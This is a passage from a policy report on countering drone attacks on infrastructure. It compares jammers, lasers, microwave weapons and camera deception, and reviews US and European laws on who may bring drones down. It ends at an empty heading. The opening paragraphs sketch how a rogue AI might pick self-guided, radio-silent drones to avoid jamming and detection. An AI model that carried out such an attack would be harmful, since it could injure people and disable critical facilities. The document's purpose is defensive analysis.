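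A rogue AI would probably gain less from fibre-optic control than an army does, because the cable leads back to a launch point where someone has to set up the equipment and police might find it. Preprogrammed routes and onboard vision would suit an AI better. If the AI had to write its own guidance software, its drones might still be vulnerable to jamming of satellite navigation, as Anthropic's simulated flights suggested. Finished military software, if the AI could obtain it, might avoid this weakness.

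Self-guided drones are also harder to detect. A radio-frequency sensor can still find one that transmits video or broadcasts Remote ID, but not one that transmits nothing. Defenders would then depend on radars, which were much slower to locate drones in NUSTL's trials, and would have no signal to help identify the drone's model.

### Nets, guns, interceptors and lasers

Physical countermeasures can work on any drone, however it navigates, because every drone needs an intact airframe, a power supply and working electronics. But these countermeasures have to track the drone much more accurately than a jammer does, and most stop one drone at a time.

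A net tangles a drone's rotors. A person can fire a net from the ground at very short range, or an interceptor drone can carry one to the target. Guns break drones apart, but small, fast drones are hard to hit, and bullets that miss come down somewhere else.

Interceptor drones chase the target and ram it, blow it up or catch it. Ukraine has developed them to counter growing Russian attacks by propeller and jet drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Interceptors may depend on communications that an enemy can disrupt. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that interruptions to the Starlink satellite internet service threaten Ukraine's recent progress against jet drones. Civilian defenders could face a similar problem if their own jammers cut the link to their interceptors, or if an AI attacked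 the network carrying that link.

A laser heats one spot on the drone until something fails. Hitting a sensor damages the drone, while hitting the battery or fuel tank can destroy it, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Damaging the camera could stop a drone that steers by sight, though a drone already close to a large building might hit it anyway.

A laser can engage only one drone at a time, must stay on it for some time and needs clear air, as *A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) notes. Suppose a laser needs 5 seconds to disable each drone and 3 more to aim at the next. It could stop five drones in a 40-second engagement window, and a sixth would get through. In fog or heavy rain, it might not stop any.

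A crew that can destroy a drone must still decide whether to fire. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) describes two mistakes. In February 2026, US border officers in Texas fired a laser at what may have been a party balloon. The FAA, which had not been consulted, closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to the same border agency. Such errors would be more likely with drones that send no signal, because crews would have less information to identify them by.

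### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon emits a beam that creates electrical currents in a drone's wiring, disrupting or destroying its electronics. This works whether the drone is controlled by radio, through a cable or by a computer. The beam is wide enough to hit several drones at once, so microwaves may be the best defense against an AI that flies many self-guided drones together.

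Public trials have gone well. In August 2025 Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas weapon to US and allied officials in Indiana. According to Epirus (2025), the weapon disabled all 61 drones, 49 of them with a single pulse. When two drones flew close together, it brought down the one an audience member had chosen and left the other in the air until the next shot. In June 2026 a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a test in New Mexico, Scoles reports.

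British soldiers have tested a similar weapon in Wales. They stopped more than 100 drones during the trial and defeated two swarms in a single engagement, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*. Each swarm had eight drones, according to The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). The UK government's *British soldiers successfully test drone killer radiowave weapon for first time* gives the weapon's range as up to 1 kilometre. Army Technology reports that it works on drones that cannot be jammed.

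In at least one public test, in December 2025, a smaller, vehicle-mounted version of Leonidas disabled a fibre-optic drone at a US government site, according to Epirus. The company has not published the weapon's specifications, and analysts think it is meant for close-range defence, according to Militarnyi's *Neutralizes Fiber-Optic Drones*.

The Indiana result is less conclusive than 61 separate successes would be. Going by the company's description, the weapon brought down those drones in only seven engagements, with one pulse accounting for 49 of them. A weapon that failed in 35% of engagements would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding seven times in a row. The company also arranged the event for an audience, and the crew knew the drones were coming.

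Jafari and Anbarjafari used a computer simulation to estimate what a small microwave weapon might do in less favourable conditions. They first calculated its chance of disabling an ordinary consumer drone with everything well aligned. They then ran 10,000 trials at each distance, with random variations in the weapon's power and aim, the angle of the drone's wiring and the toughness of its parts. The chance of success fell sharply:

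| Distance to the drone | Simple calculation | With random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 83% | 51% |
| 30 m | 44% | 25% |
| 40 m | 20% | 13% |

Those figures are for a continuous beam. Short pulses with 20 times the power would raise the distance at which the weapon disables 90% of drones from about 18 metres to 88. This estimate is probably too high, because it comes from the simple calculation, and another part of the paper gives about 45 metres for what appears to be the same pulse. The simulation also relies on damage thresholds from other studies, so its results need checking against real drones. The British range of 1 kilometre is compatible with these results because it comes from a different and probably much larger weapon.

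A countermeasure's range limits how much of the engagement window it can use. In the earlier example, defenders had to stop the drone at least 200 metres from the site. A weapon at the site with a range of 88 metres would always act too late, so the crew would have to place several further out to cover every likely approach. A weapon at the site with a range of 1 kilometre would give the crew 40 seconds (800 m ÷ 20 m/s) to stop a drone flying at 20 m/s, or 20 seconds at 40 m/s.

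A continuous beam may also be too slow. In the simulation, the beam needed about 6 seconds to damage a drone at 40 metres and 1.5 seconds at 20 metres. A drone flying at 20 m/s would cover the last 40 metres in 2 seconds. Pulses can do the damage almost instantly.

The beam could also affect people and equipment. Jafari and Anbarjafari calculate that members of the public in the path of the continuous beam would have to stay 161 metres away, although the weapon stops only about one drone in eight at 40 metres. The pulsed version has a fifth of the average power, which would cut this distance to about 72 metres. Aiming upwards would keep the beam off people, but this is harder when a drone flies low over a crowd. Epirus says its own weapon is safe for people when operators use it as intended.

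A beam that can wreck a drone's circuits might also damage nearby electronics, such as cameras, phones, control equipment or an airliner's instruments. A power station surrounded by open land could probably manage this risk more easily than a city stadium or an airport.

### Misleading the drone's camera

If software steers a drone using images from its camera, defenders could try to deceive the software. The best-known attempt is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Irvine. It works on drones that automatically follow a person, which many consumer models can do.

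A drone that follows a person by camera draws a box around them in its video and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person walks away, the drone flies closer. Researchers exploited this by printing a computer-generated pattern on an umbrella. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the software locks onto a small part of the pattern, so the box shrinks and the drone approaches until someone can catch it or knock it down.

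The researchers first tested the idea against four tracking programs whose workings they knew. For safety, a researcher carried the drone forward by hand as the software would have flown it. The trials began with the drone 6 to 12 metres away, so in some it was already within the 9-metre range of a net gun. In all the others, the umbrellas drew it into that range. Only the two umbrellas with a more advanced pattern, which kept working as the drone got nearer, brought it close enough to hit.

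They then tried three consumer drones whose software they had not seen, with ten real flights for each:

- The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within net range on 60% of flights but never close enough to crash.
- The DJI Neo, which normally follows from about 2 metres, crashed on 60% of flights.
- The HoverAir X1, which follows from a similar distance, crashed on 80%.

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method transfers poorly to software they have not studied, a serious limit for a defender who cannot know what software an attacker has installed. However, existing checks for this kind of deception did not reliably catch it. One check detected the basic pattern in about 61% of cases, but in only 3% after the researchers adapted the pattern to avoid it.

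FlyTrap would be of little use at a power station. It is designed for drones that follow people from within about 20 metres, while an attacking drone might fly to a fixed position without following anyone. It also pulls the drone closer, which is dangerous if the drone carries explosives. Defenders would need a pattern that made the drone miss or lose its target from hundreds of metres away, which the experiments did not test.

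Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* reports that the researchers told the manufacturers about the weakness. The ACLU wants the makers of takeover tools to do the same. Disclosure has the same drawback for defenders in both cases, because a software update could make the takeover tool or the umbrella useless. An AI that wrote its own tracking software could also test it against published patterns before using it. Visual deception might add a cheap extra layer of defence, but no site should depend on it.

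### Which countermeasures work on which drones

In the table, "set route" means a drone that follows satellite navigation without a pilot, and "machine vision" means one that no longer needs satellite or radio signals. A drone may switch between methods during a flight.

| Countermeasure | Radio-controlled | Set route | Machine vision | Fibre-optic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Usually works; the drone hovers, lands or flies home | No effect if it needs no commands | No effect | No effect |
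| Jamming or faking satellite signals | Partial; the pilot can steer by video | Often works, with unpredictable results | Little effect | Little effect; the pilot steers by video |
| Taking over the control link | Works on models the system knows | No effect if it accepts no commands | No effect | No effect |
| Misleading the camera | Little effect on a human pilot | No effect | Shown only on drones that follow people | Little effect on a human pilot |
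| Nets, guns and interceptor drones | Can work, usually on one drone at a time | Same | Same | Same |
| Lasers | Can work in clear air, on one drone at a time | Same | Same; may also blind the camera | Same |
| High-power microwaves | Can work on several drones at once, within range | Same | Same | One successful public test |

Civilian agencies mostly use the first three methods, which do little or nothing against the two types of drone on the right. The lower rows look better, but "can work" applies only if defenders have found the drone, know it is hostile and have the equipment ready.

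### A test without radio signals

The unannounced test at an empty stadium suggested earlier could compare radio-controlled drones with otherwise identical drones that guide themselves and send no signal. The crew would have only equipment that a civilian operator could realistically buy. Independent testers would count how many drones of each kind the crew stopped before they reached the minimum safe distance.

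Comparing the two results would show how much protection remains. If the crew stopped 90% of the radio-controlled drones and 30% of the radio-silent ones, for example, the defence would keep a third of its effectiveness. The testers should repeat the flights at night, in bad weather and with different numbers of drones. They should also include birds, balloons and lawful drones, because otherwise a crew that fired at everything would get a perfect score.

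A defence would have to succeed in 59 independent attempts without a failure before testers could be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of attacks by drones that fly without a radio link. A swarm disabled by a single pulse should count as one attempt.

The US government has started some of this work. DHS has run field trials that included "dark drones", which emit little or no radio signal, though The Cipher Brief reported at the time that officials were still reviewing the results. A newer US military programme will test three lasers and the Leonidas microwave weapon (US Department of War, *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program*, 2026). These will be the first systems the programme fields and tests at US bases (Scanlon, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, 2026). The five bases are in Arizona, Texas,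 Washington State, North Dakota and Missouri, according to Scoles.

The programme, which the military is coordinating with the FAA, will collect data on performance and cost. It could reveal a lot about the effects of weather, the weapons' reliability and the risk to other aircraft. But a military base has trained crews and controls who comes in, so good results there would not prove that the same weapons could protect a stadium. If the military published success rates against radio-silent drones separately, civilian operators could judge how well the weapons work against them before buying.

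## Who may bring down a drone in the United States, and how fast

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies in the United States had the right to use counter-drone weapons. Congress then extended that right to state and local police and to prison agencies, on condition that the FBI trains their officers. A company that runs a power station or a stadium still does not have it, even if it buys such a weapon.

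### Why stopping a drone was a crime

Congress wrote the relevant laws to protect airliners, phone calls, satellites and computers, mostly before small drones were common. But US law treats a drone as an aircraft and its control signals as communications, so almost anything a defender does to a drone may break at least one of these laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) describes the main conflicts, and the table matches them to the statutes.

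| What the defender does | Federal law it may break |
|---|---|
| Shoots down or otherwise damages the drone | The aircraft destruction statute (18 U.S.C. 32) |
| Takes over the control link | The aircraft piracy statute (49 U.S.C. 46502) and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Jams the control link | Section 333 of the Communications Act |
| Jams or fakes satellite signals | Section 333 and the ban on interfering with satellites |
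| Reads the control signals to find the drone or its pilot | The Wiretap Act and the Pen/Trap Statute |

Even detecting a drone can be illegal, because some radio-frequency sensors intercept communications between the drone and its pilot. Radar, cameras and microphones do not raise this problem.

The laws discourage private defence long before any attack. A prosecutor might decline to charge a plant manager who jammed a drone carrying explosives, but a company can't buy a jammer, train staff and arrange insurance based only on that possibility.

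In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from most of these laws when they protect certain high-risk sites (6 U.S.C. § 124n). The Defense Department has a similar power under a separate section. Local police could take part only as deputies whom the FBI trained and brought into its task forces, where they acted under federal authority, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*.

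Federal teams could meet only a tiny fraction of venues' requests for help. Morgan Lewis' *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026) argues that a system of federal task forces and deputies was unlikely to grow enough to cover many events at once.

### The SAFER SKIES Act

The SAFER SKIES Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It amended section 124n to give state, local, tribal and territorial police and correctional agencies their own exemption. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* now allows them to do six things:

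- detect and track a drone, including by intercepting its control signals
- warn its pilot
- disrupt control of it
- take control of it
- confiscate it
- use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it.

Local agencies may bring down drones to protect people, large events, critical infrastructure and prisons, without waiting for federal officials to put a site on a list. Their powers end on 31 December 2031 unless Congress renews them, so a city that buys equipment now can count on being legally allowed to use it for about five years.

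The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security issued an interim rule on 1 July 2026 that put the act into practice. It took effect the same day, although the public could comment until 4 September. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026) and the sections after it set out two levels of certification:

| | Detection and warning | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Online, about 90 minutes | Two weeks at an FBI centre in Alabama, or an approved site |
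| What officers may do | Intercept signals to find a drone, warn the pilot, confiscate a drone on the ground | Also disrupt, take over, disable or destroy a drone in flight |
| Advance notice | None for sensors that do not transmit | 30 days |
| Emergency exception | No | Yes |

Prison officers can take a shorter mitigation course that is valid only at prisons. Anyone who operates a countermeasure must also hold an ordinary commercial drone pilot's certificate. The person who gives the command to the equipment must hold this certificate, even if a certified supervisor is present.

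Before its first operation, a police force must adopt a written policy and have a lawyer review it. Each operation needs a plan that a senior official signs and a lawyer certifies. The force must normally notify federal agencies 30 days ahead and submit the plan at least seven days ahead. It does not have to wait for approval from the Justice or Homeland Security departments, but it must coordinate with the FAA. It also needs authorisation for any equipment that transmits from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian use of radio.

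A plan normally lasts up to 30 days, but a standing plan for a permanent site such as a power station can cover up to 365 days. The standing plan is the most useful part of the rule for infrastructure, because nobody can give 30 days' notice of a surprise attack.

### The approved technologies mostly need a radio link

Police may use only technologies on a federal list. Once the government has approved specific products in a category, police may use only those products in that category. The first product list had 21 systems from seven vendors, in three categories, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take Down Drones* (2026). The technologies ASIS names are sensors that intercept control signals, tools that take over the control link, and jammers.

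All three work through radio, so at best they could disrupt a self-guided drone's satellite navigation. The rule also allows for physical countermeasures, since it requires anyone who nets a drone in flight to have mitigation certification. But until the government adds such equipment to the list and the FBI teaches officers to use it, a local force acting on its own authority may have no lawful way to stop a drone steered by machine vision. Federal crews are not bound by this list, so they could bring net-carrying interceptors to the World Cup.

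Roborounds, which makes anti-drone projectiles, commented that jamming had pushed the armies in Ukraine towards drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the spread of such drones there supports it.

The list may now grow faster. In November 2026, five federal departments agreed on a shared process for assessing, testing and deploying counter-drone systems (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment*, 2026).

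### What counts as a credible threat

Police may act against a drone in flight only if they reasonably conclude, after considering everything they know at the time, that it is a credible threat. The rule's examples of evidence include intelligence, flight in restricted airspace, an approach towards a protected site, failure to respond to warnings, and a suspicious attachment. One strong sign can be enough. Earlier incursions do not justify action without some present sign that this aircraft is dangerous.

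The test concerns the risk from the drone, so officers do not have to establish whether a terrorist, a foreign state or an AI is responsible, the question that most occupied the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. If a self-guided drone did not respond to a warning, that would also add to the evidence that it is a threat, even though no pilot was there to hear the warning.

Officers must then choose the least disruptive method that will work, warn the pilot if there is time, and hold back if acting would endanger the public more than the drone does. They must also make reasonable efforts to confirm that the target is not a known lawful aircraft. This check is better suited to stray police helicopters and delivery flights than to hijacked drones. The rule has no separate instruction for an approved drone that has been hijacked, and an officer who finds it on the approved list might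 hesitate too long.

The certified operator makes the final decision. A commander may order the operator to hold fire but may not order a shot that the operator considers unjustified. This protects bystanders from an anxious superior. It also saves time because the operator does not have to call headquarters for approval.

### How many officers have the training

The FBI's centre had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn’t keeping pace with demand* (2026) reported that the FBI expected to train 250 more mitigation officers by the end of September 2027. According to FedScoop, those officers would bring the total trained over three years to about 1,000, but this presumably includes federal staff and others outside the new programme.

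If all 250 are state and local officers, the total will reach 311. A round-the-clock post needs about five officers, so 311 could staff roughly 62 posts nationwide, with one operator on duty at each. Charles Werner, head of the non-profit DroneResponders, told FedScoop that the United States has about 340 metropolitan cities. He said some departments needed 16 hours of cover but could manage only six, because the officers they had sent for training also had other duties.

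The Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress in June that the FBI has more applicants than it can accept. Money is another obstacle. Michael Torphy, an FBI official, has said that a mitigation operation can often cost around $500,000. He expects most local agencies to settle for detection, which would let them warn a plant about an attack but not stop the drones.

A certified force may protect a site in another force's area under a written agreement, which can be a standing one that covers a county or a state. Rural plants could then rely on a regional team, though only a team already at the site could respond within a minute or two.

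### The FCC's temporary permission

The list of laws that the SAFER SKIES Act sets aside does not include Section 333, the ban on interfering with radio. The FCC tried to close this gap on 2 July 2026. According to its fact sheet, *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, it took four steps:

- It let manufacturers import and sell listed equipment to police before the usual FCC approval.
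- It gave police temporary permission to transmit with listed systems anywhere in the country.
- It ruled that certified police who jam drones under the act do not violate Section 333.
- It ruled that companies may test jammers under an experimental licence if they control both the jammer and the drone.

The permission to transmit lasts only 180 days, according to the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), so it expires around 29 December 2026. If nothing replaces it, local police will need another FCC authorisation to use a jammer or a takeover tool. They could still listen for drones with receivers that do not transmit, and federal crews could continue as before.

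CTIA, the US mobile phone industry's trade association, asked the FCC on 3 August to reconsider all four steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) summarises its petitions. CTIA fears that jammers will disrupt lawful communications, and it wants police to notify, coordinate with or get approval from the affected networks before they deploy one. It also wants a "stop buzzer", a way to have a jammer switched off at once if it causes harm. It would prefer to begin with a monitored pilot programme, and it objects that the FCC waived 18 whole parts of its rules when a few specific waivers might have been enough.

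CTIA argues that the FCC cannot grant an exemption from Section 333 that Congress left out. The FCC relies on derivative immunity, a doctrine that can protect people who act for the federal government. CTIA responds that local police act on their own behalf under the new law. The interim rule supports CTIA on this point, since it describes a local force as acting "under its own certified authority" even when a federal agency leads the operation.

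The FCC's position has some support in the act, though, because one of the six permitted actions is interfering with the radio communications that control a drone, and it would be odd for Congress to authorise jamming and leave it illegal. A short amendment adding Section 333 to the list of exemptions would settle the matter more securely than either side's reading of the current text.

The last replies to the petitions were due on 29 September. By early December there was no sign of a decision, though a police force planning to protect a New Year's Eve event would want one soon. The law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* lists no counter-drone item on the agenda for the FCC's 17 December meeting. But the FCC's staff bureaus issued the July orders without a vote by the commissioners, so they could extend the permission the same way.

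### What a private site operator still may not do

A private site operator may watch for drones, or hire a company to do so, with radar, cameras, microphones and Remote ID receivers, and with radio sensors that do not intercept communications. It may not jam a drone, take it over, net it in flight or shoot it down.

Hiring a contractor does not get around the ban. The rule bars police from letting a contractor operate a countermeasure or decide whether a drone is a threat, and it specifically excludes "turnkey" services. However, the act treats a private company that runs a prison for a state or local law enforcement agency as a correctional agency, so its employees can apparently qualify for powers unavailable to guards at a privately owned nuclear plant.

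Police who intercept a drone's control signals may not normally share the results, which can include the pilot's position, with the plant. They may share radar tracks and camera images, because collecting those requires no exemption. A plant that wants early warning should therefore ask for a radar or camera feed, since these sensors also detect drones without a radio link.

The *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let owners of airports and critical infrastructure use sensors that intercept signals, but the SAFER SKIES Act gave that power only to police and correctional agencies.

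In May 2026, the FAA proposed limits on flights over infrastructure, a decade after Congress asked for them. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Preparing critical infrastructure operators for section 2209* points out that these limits would not let a site operator interfere with a drone. A restriction could last up to five years before renewal, according to Venable (2026), and most applications would first go through at least 30 days of public comment. A restriction would still help police, because flying in restricted airspace counts as evidence of a credible threat.

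### A surprise attack on a power station

Suppose a drone flies at a power station one night and the defenders have 90 seconds to engage it, as in the earlier example. The amount of that time spent on legal requirements depends mainly on what the local police did months before.

At a plant with no plan and no certified officers, the radar detects the drone, and the guards call the police and move staff indoors, but they are not allowed to do anything to the aircraft. Officers who arrive in time can search for a pilot and confiscate a drone that has landed. Without mitigation training, they are not allowed to act against one in flight, even in an emergency. Most US plants are probably in this position, since few officers have the training.

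**Certified officers nearby but no plan for the plant.** Despite the 30-day notice requirement, certified officers may act first and send the required notifications within two hours if a credible threat puts human life at imminent risk and there is no time to coordinate. But their equipment is not at the plant, and a team ten minutes away would arrive more than eight minutes after the drone.

The exception also depends on danger to life. A drone flying at a staffed control room clearly qualifies, but one flying at a remote, unstaffed transformer station may not, even though losing the station could cut off power to a hospital. An officer would have only seconds to decide whether that indirect danger is enough.

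**With a standing plan and a certified officer on duty**, the force has already completed the notices and coordination, so only the decisions remain. Suppose the sensor takes 3 seconds to locate the drone, and the officer needs 15 seconds to judge the threat, 10 to check for lawful flights, and 10 to consider bystanders and choose a method. That leaves 52 seconds to stop the drone. With the slower of the two radars in NUSTL's trials, the attack would be over before the officer could start judging the threat.

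With the faster drone in the earlier example, the officer has only 20 seconds, but the same steps would take 38. The officer could save time by having approved flights marked on the screen and agreeing beforehand which behaviour calls for immediate action. The rule helps a little because it requires a warning only when time permits.

The table shows when each requirement takes up time.

| Requirement | When | Time |
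|---|---|---|
| FBI mitigation course | Months before | Two weeks, plus the wait for a place |
| Agency policy and legal review | Months before | No fixed period |
| Notice to federal agencies | Before the plan starts | 30 days |
| Submission of the operations plan | Before the plan starts | At least 7 days |
| Judging the threat and the risk to bystanders | During the attack | Seconds |
| Checking for lawful aircraft | During the attack | Seconds |
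| Notice to the FAA for air traffic control | After switching on the countermeasure | Within 5 minutes, or as soon as practicable |
| Report to federal agencies | After the attack | Within 48 hours |

Officers give the five-minute notice after they act, so it does not delay them. The rules that determine whether anyone with authority is there at all do the most harm to a plant caught by surprise. An attacker could look through hundreds of plants for one without that protection, and an AI could keep searching for a long time. Otto and SammyDMartin argue persuasively that lawful defenders start with a handicap, but most of the handicap here comes from a lack of preparation and could shrink without any change in the law.

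A standing plan would still not be enough against a self-guided drone. The emergency exception lets the officer act without advance coordination, but it does not add nets or interceptors to the list of approved equipment. If the officer has only a jammer, the drone may keep flying toward its target for all 52 seconds.

### Reasons for the limits

Air safety is the strongest reason for caution. A mistaken shot could hit a police helicopter or an air ambulance, and signals that confuse a drone's navigation could also affect an airliner's. Near a busy airport, a jammer used by an untrained person could easily be more dangerous than the average stray drone. Few plant guards know what else is flying nearby, whereas the rule requires police to find out before each operation and to tell air traffic control when they switch on a countermeasure.

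CTIA's concern about phone networks is also reasonable. Most drones that defenders meet are harmless, so frequent jamming would disrupt many people for little benefit. A monitored pilot programme would measure the damage but delay protection for cities outside it. Requiring a stop buzzer and notice to nearby networks at sites with standing plans seems a better compromise, because police there have weeks to arrange both.

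Counter-drone equipment can threaten civil liberties because it can reveal where a pilot is standing. Police could use it to find a journalist filming a protest. The rule bars the use of these powers solely to monitor or disrupt people exercising their right to free expression, and it normally requires police to delete intercepted control signals within 180 days. Police must also keep a record of each use for at least six years. None of these protections slows an officer during an attack, so weakening them would barely improve security.

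The limits on who may bring down a drone are harder to judge. Training guards at the most important plants to the police standard, and authorising them to act, would keep someone with that power on site day and night. But it would let private employees destroy other people's aircraft, and a company might be too quick to see a threat to its own property. Congress could start with a few nuclear plants, whose guards are already armed and closely regulated, and require the same certification, reports and audits that it requires for police.

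### Is the law or the equipment the tighter limit?

The SAFER SKIES Act requires the Attorney General to report to Congress by 18 December 2026 on whether local police can fully protect critical infrastructure from drones and, if they cannot, on how to extend powers to its owners. The interim rule also requires police forces to report twice a year how many requests for protection they receive from infrastructure and airport owners, and why they could not meet some of them. This requirement began only with the July rule, so the first report to Congress may have little data.

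The reasons for refusal will be more informative than the totals. If forces mostly lack certified officers, faster training would help more than a new statute or better radar. If they have officers but no suitable equipment, the problems are funding and the list of approved equipment. The figures will miss plants that never asked because they expected a refusal, so officials should survey those plants too.

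Unannounced test flights like those suggested earlier could separate the causes more directly if testers held them at a power station and varied who may decide to act and what equipment is available. In half the flights, the guards would have to wait for the police. In the other half, the guards would make the decision themselves and a certified officer would operate the countermeasure. Half of each group would use only equipment now on the approved list, and the rest would add physical countermeasures.

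Suppose defenders stopped 5% of self-guided drones under present conditions, 10% if guards could decide whether to bring them down, 10% with better equipment, and 60% with both changes. Neither reform would look worthwhile alone, but together they would prevent most attacks. A trial that changed only one condition at a time would not show this combined effect.

The rules already allow much of such a trial. Certified officers may practise against drones that their own force controls, and at federal research events they may try equipment not on the approved list. The FCC's testing ruling would help manufacturers take part, if CTIA's challenge to it fails.

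## Who may bring down a drone in Europe

Since August 2026, a power company in France can get permission to bring down a drone over its own plant, which a power company in the United States may not do. Poland has authorised security units working for infrastructure operators to bring down drones, Austria plans similar powers, and Germany has debated the question all year.

Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* that the technology for detecting and stopping drones is maturing faster than the rules on who may use it. They draw on more than 30 Reuters interviews with company executives, officials and drone experts. In some countries, it is unclear who may order a response. The question became more urgent in August, after a drone loaded with explosives was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane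 at Germany's Leipzig/Halle airport. Germany blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

### France and Poland

Article L. 213-2 of France's internal security code already let police and other state services disable drones. Since 19 August 2026, it has also let designated operators of vital infrastructure and their approved contractors do so, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). A military spending law made this change. The Journal officiel (2026), the government gazette, published it on 18 August.

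An operator first needs a protection plan that the state's local representative has approved. It then needs a permit that names the devices, the area where staff may use them and any contractors. Officials must weigh the risk to people and property before they grant the permit.

Staff may then act to stop a drone that poses an imminent threat to a protected site, or to keep drones out of certain no-fly zones. Enforcing a no-fly zone should be quicker, because staff need to know only that the drone has no permission to be there. They don't have to work out its purpose, which would be especially hard if no person were flying it.

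French operators may also get better equipment against self-guided drones than US police have on their approved list. The French government wants to offer them a catalogue of equipment, from jammers to interceptor drones. By October, its testing programme south of Paris had catalogued 17 counter-drone systems. An official told Rugamer and colleagues that France wants its enlarged list of vital sites equipped by 2027. Testing was still under way, so probably few sites have used the new law yet.

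Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, wanted tighter limits. Socialists proposed that operators act only in coordination with the state's local representative. If that meant a telephone call during an attack, it could use up most of the engagement window, whereas approval in advance would use none of it. Assemblée nationale records also include an amendment from the left-wing party La France insoumise that would have let public operators use only public employees, because the bill allowed private guards to destroy drones.

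Poland has set up restricted zones around critical energy sites, and designated security units working for the sites' operators may destroy, disable or take control of a drone that enters one. The operators have already installed counter-drone systems and trained with soldiers and police, according to Rugamer and colleagues.

Guards with the legal power to bring down a drone may still not use it. Two people at energy transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank told Reuters that they need firmer assurances, and perhaps a court ruling, on who pays if a falling drone hurts someone or damages property. A fast drone leaves a guard 20 seconds to act, and a guard worried about a lawsuit could easily hesitate that long.

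### Germany

German site operators have no explicit power to stop drones. The 16 state police forces are mainly responsible for civilian sites, while federal police protect most large airports. Thiel and Probst (2025) report in *Kompetenzrechtliche Fragen der Schaffung von Befugnisnormen zur Verteidigung gegen Drohnen* a widespread view that state police can already act under their general power to avert danger. Thiel and Probst still prefer specific rules for tools such as jammers, nets and lasers.

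Several states have been writing rules on who may bring down a drone. In April 2026 the Landtag Brandenburg (2026), the parliament of the state around Berlin, allowed police to use technical means against a drone, its controller or its control link when other methods would be hopeless or much harder. Because the rule covers the drone itself as well as the link, police could presumably use a net or an interceptor against a self-guided drone.

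Germany's armed forces could already lend the police equipment, but could not use weapons against drones when helping them. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a government bill to amend the air security act, lets soldiers do so to prevent an especially serious accident. Parliament adopted it unchanged on 26 February 2026 as the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026).

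A German state must first ask for help. The defence ministry then decides and only has to inform the interior ministry. Under the old rules, the defence minister had to decide personally and consult the interior ministry first. Ministry officials can now decide, but Berlin will still not answer a state's request within 90 seconds. The new power will help mainly where soldiers are already in place, for example because drones have returned to the same site several nights in a row.

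Constitutional law also complicates drone defence. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) argues that the armed forces are responsible for stopping reconnaissance drones over military sites, and state police for stopping them over civilian ones. On this reading, the police would handle a drone that photographs a power station, but one about to cause a disaster could justify military force. People on the ground may not be able to tell which kind of drone they are facing until the last few seconds.

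Not everyone accepts that the threat justified the change. *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, an article in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, calls the reaction to sightings in October 2025 a panic and points out that investigators had traced none of them to a foreign state. That criticism of the evidence was fair at the time. The drone at Leipzig/Halle is much stronger evidence of danger, although we can infer little from one drone on the ground about how many of the earlier sightings were real.

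On the day it passed the amendment, the Bundestag adopted a resolution on site operators. In it, the Bundestag accepted that the authorities may not always be able to protect every site, because reaction times are short. An operator might rely on its property rights or on the civil-law defence of necessity, but the limits of both are unclear. The Bundestag asked the government to examine whether operators should have powers of their own and, if so, to draft a law.

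Germany's federal and state interior ministers agreed on a draft joint counter-drone strategy on 4 December. There was still no concrete bill by then, according to Radio Hamburg's *Innenministerkonferenz endet mit Beratung zu Drohnenabwehr*. Hesse's interior minister wants similar rules in every state, since many infrastructure companies work in several. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IMK in Hamburg* quotes Lower Saxony's minister, who wants operators eventually to be able to detect drones and, under certain conditions, stop them, without weakening the state's monopoly on force.

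The government would also have to decide which companies qualify. A law on protecting critical facilities took effect in March 2026, but in early September the ministry had still not issued the ordinance that defines them, according to dpa-AFX's *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

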